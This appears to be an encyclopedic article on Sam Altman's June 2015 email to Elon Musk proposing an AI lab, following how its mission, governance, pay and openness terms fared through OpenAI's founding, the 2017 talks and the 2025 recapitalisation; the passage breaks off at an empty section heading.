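# Sam Altman's June 2015 Email on OpenAI's Mission and Governance

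## What the June 2015 email proposed

On 24 June 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator (YC), emailed Elon Musk a plan, in five numbered points, for a small "AI lab" that would build the first general AI. Musk replied late that evening, "Agree on all." That December the two men and several others launched OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Musk has since sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of breaking the terms on which he backed the organisation, and the email became public through his lawsuit.

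### Altman, Musk and Google in 2015

YC is an accelerator that gives young companies money and advice in return for equity. Musk ran the rocket company SpaceX and the electric car company Tesla. He had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, to fund research on the risks of advanced AI. This was a large donation to a field that was then tiny. Two of the established institutes working on those risks had budgets of about $1 million a year each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

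The technology at issue was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, was not AGI because it could only play chess. Definitions of AGI vary, and the two sides in the later lawsuits used slightly different ones. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, described a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against him, defined AGI more strictly as systems that are generally smarter than humans and outperform them at most economically valuable work. Altman wrote only "general AI" in the June email and did not define it.

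Musk feared that Google would develop advanced AI first. In January 2014 news broke that Google was buying DeepMind, then one of the most advanced AI companies. Musk says he had heard of the plan a few weeks earlier and had tried, with the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek, to raise the money to buy DeepMind himself. He told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's chief, should not control the future of AI. Musk also says that he and Page had quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and that Page called him a "specist" for siding with humans. Musk gave this account as a plaintiff, and Page might tell it differently. But Altman also put the worry about Google in writing in 2015, so Musk's word is not the only evidence for it.

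Altman had by then made his own fears public. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. Without being malicious, a system pursuing some other goal might wipe people out because it had a use for the resources they live on, and he noted that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in early March, he asked the US and all other governments to monitor the groups developing it, require safeguards such as computers cut off from any network, and fund groups that complied. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) is fairly representative of the technology press's response.

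On 25 May, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought they could recruit many of the top 50 or so people. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works", and the project would comply with all regulation and push for it. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation", according to the court record reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

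### The mission and the case for distributed AI

The first point of the plan Altman sent a month later was the lab's mission, which was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". (OpenAI's counterclaims date this phrase to May 2015, but it comes from the email of 24 June.) In the same sentence, Altman explained individual empowerment as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He meant that the power of general AI should be spread among many people rather than held by one person or group. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* paraphrases this as a promise of AGI for the benefit of all. That is close, but Altman's phrase is about who holds the power, and an AI controlled by a single company could still benefit everybody.

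Why would spreading it be safest? Read together with the May email, his reasoning seems to go as follows:

1. People will build general AI, and nobody can prevent it.
2. If one company or person controls it, that holder will have dangerous power over everyone else.
3. If many people have it, they can keep one another in check.
4. So the safest course is for a lab that intends to spread the power to get there first.

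Altman wrote out the first step in May. His remark about Google at most implies the second, and the third appears in neither email. In June he gave Musk the conclusion, softened by "seems", without arguing for it. This is not surprising, since Musk had tried to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands and presumably needed little persuading.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Altman defended when OpenAI launched that December. In an interview excerpted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, he compared AIs with people. Most humans are good and together they contain the few who are not, and he thought a great many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. But if there were a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, he thought nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

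The blogger Scott Alexander responded within days on Slate Star Codex. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagines a cheap nuclear device that anyone could build at home and that would blow up half the planet if built slightly wrong. The elites, pleased that no country can now monopolise the bomb, send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Spreading a technology guards against monopoly but not against accidents by well-meaning people, and it gives more of them the chance to cause one. Alexander also objected that everyone in the interview kept asking who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as though it were an ordinary tool.

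This objection is a good one, and especially awkward for Altman because his own February post was mainly about accidents. In March he had explicitly distinguished the danger of malevolent people misusing AI from that of AI "acting unpredictably", and distribution at best addresses the misuse. He had also wanted the law to require that the first superhuman system do nothing in the world beyond detecting others like it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to take the first general AI and empower individuals with it. He may have had a milder, roughly human-level system in mind in June, but he did not say so.

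Altman seems to have seen that distributing power would not be enough. He followed the mission with a separate sentence: "More generally, safety should be a first-class requirement." To engineers, a first-class requirement is one that a team designs for from the start. But Altman did not say what this requirement would involve. The March post had listed concrete safeguards, including outside review of code and human approval for each round of self-improvement. The June email lists no safeguards, sets no test that a system must pass, and gives nobody the job of stopping the work if a system fails.

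The mission itself has a further difficulty. A lab cannot give away the power of the first general AI until it has that power. For a while it would be the sole holder, which is the situation the argument is against, and the outcome would depend on who ran the lab.

### Governance, ownership and pay

In the email's second point, Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people and expanding from there. He had a spare building in Mountain View, California, for them.

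The third point, the longest, deals with control. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant where it was not obvious. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* has three of the names blacked out, but The Verge's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) gives all five: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. All five had built their careers on founding or funding technology companies, and none was an AI researcher. Altman wrote that he would "propose" them, and nothing in the email suggests that he had asked Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz. It is also unclear whether they would have agreed about the danger. Gates had described himself as "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence", as quoted in the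 *Superintelligence FAQ*, but Musk's federal *Complaint* (August 2024) alleges that Gates played down Musk's fears as "panic".

A hypothetical case illustrates the kind of decision the five-person board could have faced. Suppose the lab builds a system that designs new medicines, and a drug company offers to put it in every hospital within a year in return for ten years of exclusive rights. The lab could instead publish the system, which would let anyone use it, including someone who wanted to design a poison. Honest people could disagree about which option is better for the world, and the board might split three to two.

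The odd number of members suggests that the majority would win, but Altman did not say so, and with stakes this high one could as easily argue for unanimity. He gave no way to remove a member who had a stake in the drug company or to replace one who resigned in protest. Nobody outside the group could overrule it or demand its reasons. It is also unclear how the case would reach the board, since the five were to decide only where the right use was "not obvious", and somebody would first have to judge whether it was. In practice, the research team would probably have made that judgment.

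This was an email, not a set of bylaws. Altman wrote that they should "start with" five people, and lawyers setting up a real foundation would have had to fill most of these gaps. In the United States, state law supplies default voting rules for nonprofit corporations, and state attorneys general supervise charities. But the gaps matter to anyone who wants to treat the email as a statement of agreed terms, because it contains only five names and a phrase about who would control general AI. It also gives five rich men the final say over that technology, which conflicts with the aim of distributing power.

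The design shows some thought about conflicts of interest. Altman wrote that the lab would eventually hire someone to run the team, and that this person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". This would keep the manager with the most to gain from releasing the technology, in money or reputation, out of decisions about how to use it. The drawback is that the person who understood the system best would have no vote.

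The pay rule has the same purpose. Researchers would get a competitive salary and "significant financial upside", but the upside would be equity in YC, "uncorrelated to what they build". Suppose an ordinary AI start-up is worth $100 million and Anna, who works there, owns 1 per cent of it, or $1 million. Ben works at Altman's proposed lab and holds $1 million of YC equity. Each team has a product ready that would triple the value of an ordinary company, and each has test results suggesting a one in ten chance that the product will do serious harm. Another year of testing would settle whether it will, but a rival may launch in the meantime.

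If Anna's company launches now, her stake rises to $3 million, so arguing for delay puts $2 million of her own money at risk. Ben's lab belongs to a foundation, so he has no stake in it that could triple, and his $1 million stays roughly the same whatever he recommends.

The separation would have been incomplete. YC owns stakes in many start-ups, and some of them might build on the lab's work. If the product made YC's holdings 2 per cent more valuable, Ben would gain $20,000, a hundredth of what Anna would make. He might also want to be famous or to beat Google, and no pay rule would change that. Altman claimed only that the arrangement would eliminate "some of the conflict", which seems about right. He had also changed his mind since May, when he offered start-up pay "if it works". That would have tied the researchers' pay to the lab's success and put them much closer to Anna's position.

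The third point also includes one sentence on openness. The founders would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source (publish for anyone to use and modify) and which not. Altman assumed that some work would stay closed.

### Musk's part and the regulation letter

In his fourth point, Altman asks whether Musk would be involved in anything besides governance. Ideally, Altman would like him to come by about once a month to talk to the team about its progress, perhaps with the title "part-time partner", which YC gave to outsiders such as the investor Peter Thiel. If Musk has no time for that, Altman writes, his public support alone would help with recruiting.

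The fifth point concerns a "regulation letter" that Altman and Musk had already been working on. According to Musk, Altman approached him in March 2015 about an open letter to the US government on AI. By April, Hassabis had heard that the letter would call on the president to regulate AI. In June, Altman proposed waiting until the lab was under way and then releasing the letter himself. He would say that, now that he was doing the work, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter.

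Altman's stated reason for the delay was tactical. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was released. The delay would also have given the lab a head start on any rules, and the email does not show which consideration mattered more to him. In March he had wanted governments to act, but by June he was content for the call for regulation to come after the lab's launch.

It is unclear what became of the letter. Both of Musk's complaints identify it as an open letter published on 28 October 2015 and signed by more than eleven thousand people, but they appear to confuse it with an earlier one. The date and number match the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a call for research that was already public in January, when Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's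 *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre dated 11 January, lists Musk among the signatories, so he had signed it about two months before Altman approached him about a different letter.

### What Altman left out

Altman asked Musk for time, advice and a public endorsement, but not for money. He named no sum. He wrote that "we'll pay" the researchers, and "we" seems to mean YC, whose building and equity he offered in the same email.

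Altman also did not rule out profit. Ownership by a foundation determines who holds the technology, but it does not stop anyone from selling products made with it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, controls a very profitable drug company. Altman set no limit on what the lab could charge or earn, and did not say whether outside investors could ever have a share. He promised a conversation about open-sourcing but did not commit the lab to publishing everything.

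Altman used the word "foundation" in the email, not "nonprofit". He probably meant the same thing, since he had written "some sort of nonprofit" to the same recipient a month earlier, but he probably didn't have an exact meaning in mind for either term.

Musk's reply, "Agree on all", does not fill any of these gaps. He agreed to the five points as Altman wrote them, including the qualifiers "ideally", "probably" and "I think". In the fourth point, Altman had asked whether Musk would take part and had offered him anything from monthly visits to a public word of support, but Musk did not say which he was agreeing to.

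## From the email to the founding of OpenAI, June 2015 to January 2016

Altman had not asked Musk for money in June, but by October he was. In an email that later became a trial exhibit, he suggested starting with a $100 million commitment and asked Musk for $30 million over five years. The $100 million was probably the target for all the donors together. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, recalled that Altman and Greg Brockman, the former technology chief of the payments company Stripe, had planned to raise that amount. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, instead reads it as Musk's own share, with the $30 million on top. Bill Gates had not yet committed, though Altman hoped to have him "locked down next week".

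In the same email, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would act as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members, and three more might join over the following year. The term "second key" presumably comes from missile launches, which require two officers to each turn a key. Researchers would need the board's approval to release something that could be dangerous, though they could still decide on their own to withhold it.

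This made the "first-class requirement" of June somewhat more specific, and it also narrowed the board's job. The five people in the June email were to decide what the technology was for, whereas the Safety Board could only veto dangerous releases, and somebody would still have to judge which releases were dangerous.

Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He did not want to fund something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction. Four months after writing "Agree on all", he evidently considered governance unsettled.

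### Musk's two November emails

On 20 November Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit called "YC AI". Its directors would be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher at Google, and they would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

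The board again had five seats, but Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz were no longer named. Sutskever was to direct the research, so his seat went against Altman's June suggestion that whoever ran the team should probably stay off the governance board. The consent rule was far more definite than anything in the June email.

Musk replied the same day. He wanted the lab to be independent of YC, and he thought that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company, which can pay profits to shareholders. In June Musk had agreed to YC equity, which Altman had chosen so that researchers' pay would not depend on their work. Stock in the C corp would have tied their pay to their work, though Musk did not say whether he wanted researchers to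 hold any.

OpenAI published the reply under a heading about the nonprofit "which Elon questioned", but he apparently didn't question it for long. In another November email to Altman, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Field gives no day for this email, but Musk very probably sent it after the reply. He began it by describing a "great call" with Brockman, and on 22 November Brockman wrote to Musk about a phone call they had just had. Brockman also asked for ideas for a new name, and Musk suggested "Freemind" in the charity email. Musk could have meant an earlier call, but then Altman would have proposed "YC AI" to him on 20 November after Musk had already asked for an independent charity.

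In the charity email, Musk also addressed two points that the June exchange had left open. He wrote that the lab should still aim to eventually bring in more than it spent and keep the surplus as cash reserves. He also offered as much of his time as was useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla, and accepted that he would have to admit "real involvement" in public.

Brockman's message of 22 November linked to a draft launch post for YC Research, *Introducing YC AI*, whose mission clearly resembled the one in the June email. The draft expressed hope for "distributed AGI", in which many independent agents would work with many different people. It said AGI should be "owned by the world", like the International Space Station. The group would share its work freely, "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety". That discretion is hard to reconcile with the consent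 rule Altman had described two days earlier, and the draft listed him and Musk only as advisors.

The draft put the funding at more than $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI says that Musk eventually gave the nonprofit less than $45 million, while other donors gave it more than $90 million.

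### The certificate of incorporation

OpenAI, Inc. came into existence on 8 December 2015, when Jonathan Levy filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware. OpenAI later attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's Attorney General. Under the certificate, the corporation's specific purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. If it dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to another charity or to a government.

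Ownership by a foundation "for the good of the world" thus survived in a much stronger form, since state officials can enforce a charity's purposes. In 2016 the nonprofit also told the tax authorities that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI plenty of discretion over open-sourcing, but in June Altman had offered only to discuss it. The certificate does not mention building the first general AI, individual empowerment or safety.

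Two versions of this text are in circulation. Musk's 2024 complaint quotes the sentence about open source. In the trial exhibit, which Field describes as the articles filed on 8 December 2015, the corporation's purpose is instead "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In that version the corporation will seek to "distribute" its technology, with no mention of open source.

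Musk's version is the original. California's Attorney General received the copy containing it on 28 August 2017. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, traces the AGI wording to amended articles filed on 23 April 2020, so the exhibit seems to be a later amendment. The confusion may have arisen because restated certificates in Delaware give the date of the original filing.

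In a letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". This fairly describes their hopes, since the November draft gives "beneficial AGI" as the long-term goal, but it was not the charity's stated legal purpose in 2015.

### The launch announcement

On the day of the filing, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk reminded Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", so the result should not be read as a careful statement of terms. In his draft, Musk wrote of spreading AI widely "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman's own version kept Musk's phrase about wills, which expresses much the same idea as individual empowerment.

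On 11 December, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) announced a nonprofit that would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit people in general, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It had nine founding staff, within Altman's June range of seven to ten, and Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The donors had committed $1 billion between them, and the list of donors did not include Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz. The announcement did not mention government regulation, which Altman had wanted to call for once the lab was under way.

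The word "safely" has since disappeared from the launch post's sentence about distributing AI. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) quoted the sentence on launch day as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) used the same words a day later. On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends "as possible". The change may have been made soon after launch, because Slate Star Codex already had the shorter wording on 17 December. The founders warned elsewhere in the post that AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but "safely" was the only limit they put on distribution.

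The phrase "individual empowerment" appears in neither the announcement nor the certificate, but Altman used it in his launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that AI would develop best if it was "about individual empowerment and making humans better". Musk similarly said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*.

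Altman also told Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". This went well beyond the June email and the certificate, and it left out the November draft's exception for safety. Anyone who knew only the interview could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI meant to publish everything.

### The bylaws, the first board and the pay

The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016, and OpenAI included them in its California filing. They settled several questions that Altman had left open in June. The board could have between one and seven directors, each with one vote, and decisions required a majority of those present. The directors were also the corporation's only members, so they elected the board and could remove any director with or without cause.

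The eleven pages of bylaws did not include the release-consent rule or anything else about safety or releasing technology. They had an article on administering grants, which suggests that the lawyers adapted a standard form for a grant-making charity. The board had general authority over everything OpenAI did, so it could have stopped a release it knew about. But the bylaws did not require researchers to ask first, which was the purpose of the release-consent rule.

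Altman may have put the rule somewhere else, such as the employment contracts or a board resolution. If he did, it seems to have had little effect, because a later OpenAI page about its mission said that "in the long term" it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

The board was also smaller than planned. Data from OpenAI's 2016 tax return on the site Siviq show three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the part-time chief operating officer. The same three appear on the California form the following year. On a board of three, any two directors could remove the third. The tax data list Sutskever only as research director, and neither of the two outsiders appears. The Associated Press article, which The Peninsula reprinted, refers to "four founding directors". The fourth may be Levy, whom the California form lists beside the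 directors as secretary and treasurer, or someone who served only briefly.

Altman's pay rule fared better, despite Musk's objection. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that the founding team had salaries of $275,000 plus 0.25 per cent of YC's stock. They could swap the stock for a $125,000 annual bonus or the same value in YC or SpaceX shares. OpenAI offered new recruits $175,000 and the bonus, which a performance review could cut to zero or raise well above $125,000. The YC stock was largely independent of what the founding team built, as Altman had wanted, but the recruits' bonuses depended on what they built, at least if the reviews rewarded technical results.

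### The objection to openness, and Musk's "Yup"

Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex, which included a parable about home-made nuclear bombs, was a response to the promises in the Levy interview. The essay also described a race between two developers. "Dr. Good" tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral" does not bother. Testing is slow, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. If he publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so openness lets the least careful developer decide how soon the AI is used.

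Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense if AI improved slowly, because there would then be many systems of similar ability and time to correct their faults. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence within weeks. There would then be almost no period in which everyone had their own AI, so distributing AI widely would achieve nothing. The argument over openness continued well into 2016, when Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that there was disagreement about it among AI safety researchers as well as outside the field.

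The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the court record, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He agreed that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He therefore thought OpenAI should "start being less open" as AI came nearer. He said the name meant that everyone should share in the benefits once AI existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

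When OpenAI quoted this sentence in 2024, it left out the bracketed remark that followed, in which Sutskever said that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Three weeks after Altman told Levy that all the work would be available to everyone, OpenAI's research director was treating openness as a temporary policy, and partly as a way to hire people. This is closer to the June email, where Altman assumed that some work would stay closed.

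Sutskever's plan only partly answers Alexander. It works if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close, but a hard takeoff would give little warning, and the lab could not take back what it had already published. Somebody would also have to decide when to stop sharing, and the bylaws that took effect two days later did not assign anyone that specific task.

Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email five minutes later. He may not have given it much thought, but he took the same position again in March. Brockman wrote to him proposing to tell a fact-checker at *Wired* that giving away research was best in the short term but that OpenAI might later hold back "a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good".

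## How OpenAI's later structure compares with the email, 2017 to 2026

By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to build AGI. In emails that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk in June that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that within a month or two the lab needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips it trained its systems on. In July he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, but donors gave the nonprofit only a small fraction of that. Altman's June 2015 email offered no guidance on what to do when donations ran short.

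### The 2017 negotiations

Musk had doubted the nonprofit form since at least December 2016. Field reports that he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". In July 2017 Brockman noted after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for "the next step".

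The four men then negotiated over a for-profit company for about six weeks. A table of shareholdings from September gave Musk 51.20 per cent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 per cent each, leaving just under 16 per cent, some of it for employees. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority, whereas Musk's adviser Jared Birchall described the table as Sutskever and Brockman's proposal. Both accounts may be right, because Shivon Zilis, a go-between, had told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent, and Brockman and Sutskever seem to have drawn up the table to suit him.

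The founders found control harder to settle than shares. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and the other founders to appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. But his proposed rules required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new director, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven indefinitely.

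On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but they no longer felt able to rely on his assurance. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create one. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied that afternoon, "Discussions are over", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

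Brockman and Sutskever were applying the June email's reasoning to one of the two men who had agreed to it. Altman's answer in June 2015 was the five-person board, but none of the messages OpenAI and Field published from the 2017 talks mentions it.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, after arguing that OpenAI could only hope to compete with Google by attaching itself to Tesla. In December 2018 he told the others that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

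### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, and the nonprofit kept control. For example, if an investor put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times that amount and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

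A term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." It put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and the nonprofit's directors would owe duties only to the nonprofit.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its authority to fire Altman, but he returned within days. Lovely (2025), in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, argues that Altman's threat to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, backed by signatures from about 90 per cent of staff, was probably pivotal in the board's reversal.

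OpenAI's lawyers later said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees signed for the money. A former employee who had signed told Lovely that this was a lie. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which staff could sell some of their shares, and the former employee said "people had millions of dollars on the line, myself included". The same person said many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. One anonymous account cannot establish why hundreds of people signed, but the conflict it describes is very close to the one Altman's June 2015 pay rule was meant to reduce. If staff had held YC stock instead, Altman's removal would have cost them little, though they might have backed him anyway.

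Investors reportedly disliked nonprofit control even more after the firing. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the business into an ordinary PBC. The separate nonprofit would have done philanthropy and had no explicit connection to AI safety, according to the November 2025 update from Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter against the restructuring. OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

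The recapitalisation followed on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and took 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. It controls the company regardless of the size of its stake, because a special class of stock gives it alone the power to appoint directors, and it can also remove them.

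The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains much the same terms as Delaware's. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company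 must also report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

The first condition changes how directors must treat the product in the example of Anna and Ben, which has a one in ten chance of serious harm. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh that risk against the money shareholders would lose from a year's delay. OpenAI's directors must ignore the shareholders' loss, though they can consider profit on questions outside safety and security, such as what to charge. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions are about safety, much as somebody would have had to decide which uses were "not obvious" under the June plan.

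OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, and said that an offering "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI was also seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both targets after weak demand (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of new money (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

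Each sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that a $122 billion funding round in March could have cut it from 26 to 22.3 per cent. The Foundation would keep its power over directors after a public offering unless its board gave up the special stock, which California's terms allow. It would have to give the state's Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

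### The terms compared

| June 2015 email | Position in 2026 | Status, with date and document |
|---|---|---|
| Create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Altered: amended articles, April 2020 |
| A foundation owns the technology | The company apparently owns the core technology, and the Foundation has access to it | Dropped: memorandum with California, October 2025 |
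| Five named people decide how to use it | The Foundation's ten directors appoint the company's board | Altered: bylaws, January 2016; memorandum with California, October 2025 |
| Whoever runs the team probably stays off the board | Altman is chief executive and sits on both boards | Dropped: Altman became chief executive in 2019; OpenAI's structure page lists him as a director |
| Researchers' equity does not depend on what they build | Employees own shares in OpenAI | Dropped: staff held stakes by 2023; ordinary stock since the October 2025 recapitalisation |
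| The founders keep discussing what to open-source | OpenAI may release some models openly and keeps others closed | Kept, loosely: Microsoft agreement, October 2025 |
| Safety is a "first-class requirement" | A committee can halt releases, and safety decisions must follow the mission alone | Altered, with more detail: memorandum with California, October 2025 |

The change in the mission is larger than it looks. The present wording does not concern who holds the power of general AI, so it is compatible with an outcome that Altman's argument of June 2015 was meant to prevent. It also no longer requires OpenAI to come first. In its charter OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to AGI before it does. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has given little sign of how it regards that promise now. (Delaware's announcement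 gives the AGI wording as the mission of 2015, the same mistake that the trial exhibit invites.)

In the June 2015 plan, nobody outside the foundation had any claim on the technology. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access" to the company's technology, which Lovely takes to mean a licence. California's terms mention the intellectual property "of the NFP or the PBC", so the Foundation may still own some. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI, as OpenAI (2025) announced on the day of the recapitalisation. The Foundation controls the company that owns the technology, so the loss of ownership matters less as long as that control is real.

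Altman is the only one of the five people named in the June email who is on the Foundation's board today. The arrangement is otherwise fairly similar, since a small group still chooses its own successors and has the final say. Nine of the ten directors also sit on the company's board, and Not For Private Gain counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are large OpenAI customers. The June email had no rule for such conflicts. California now requires that most of the company's directors be independent, but the board judges who qualifies.

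Altman followed the spirit of his pay rule longer than OpenAI did. In August 2018 he told Musk that he probably wouldn't take equity, because he liked "being completely unconflicted". In October 2022 he said he had never held any. He did have investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, such as the fusion company Helion Energy. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, own shares that rise in value if a launch goes well.

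OpenAI's later practice matches the email most closely on openness, mainly because Altman had promised so little. OpenAI has since published some of its work and withheld much of it. In 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, a move Musk called "the opposite of open". The 2025 agreement with Microsoft lets OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet certain "capability criteria". A contract with an investor therefore now governs part of what the founders were to discuss among themselves.

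### The dispute over the restructuring

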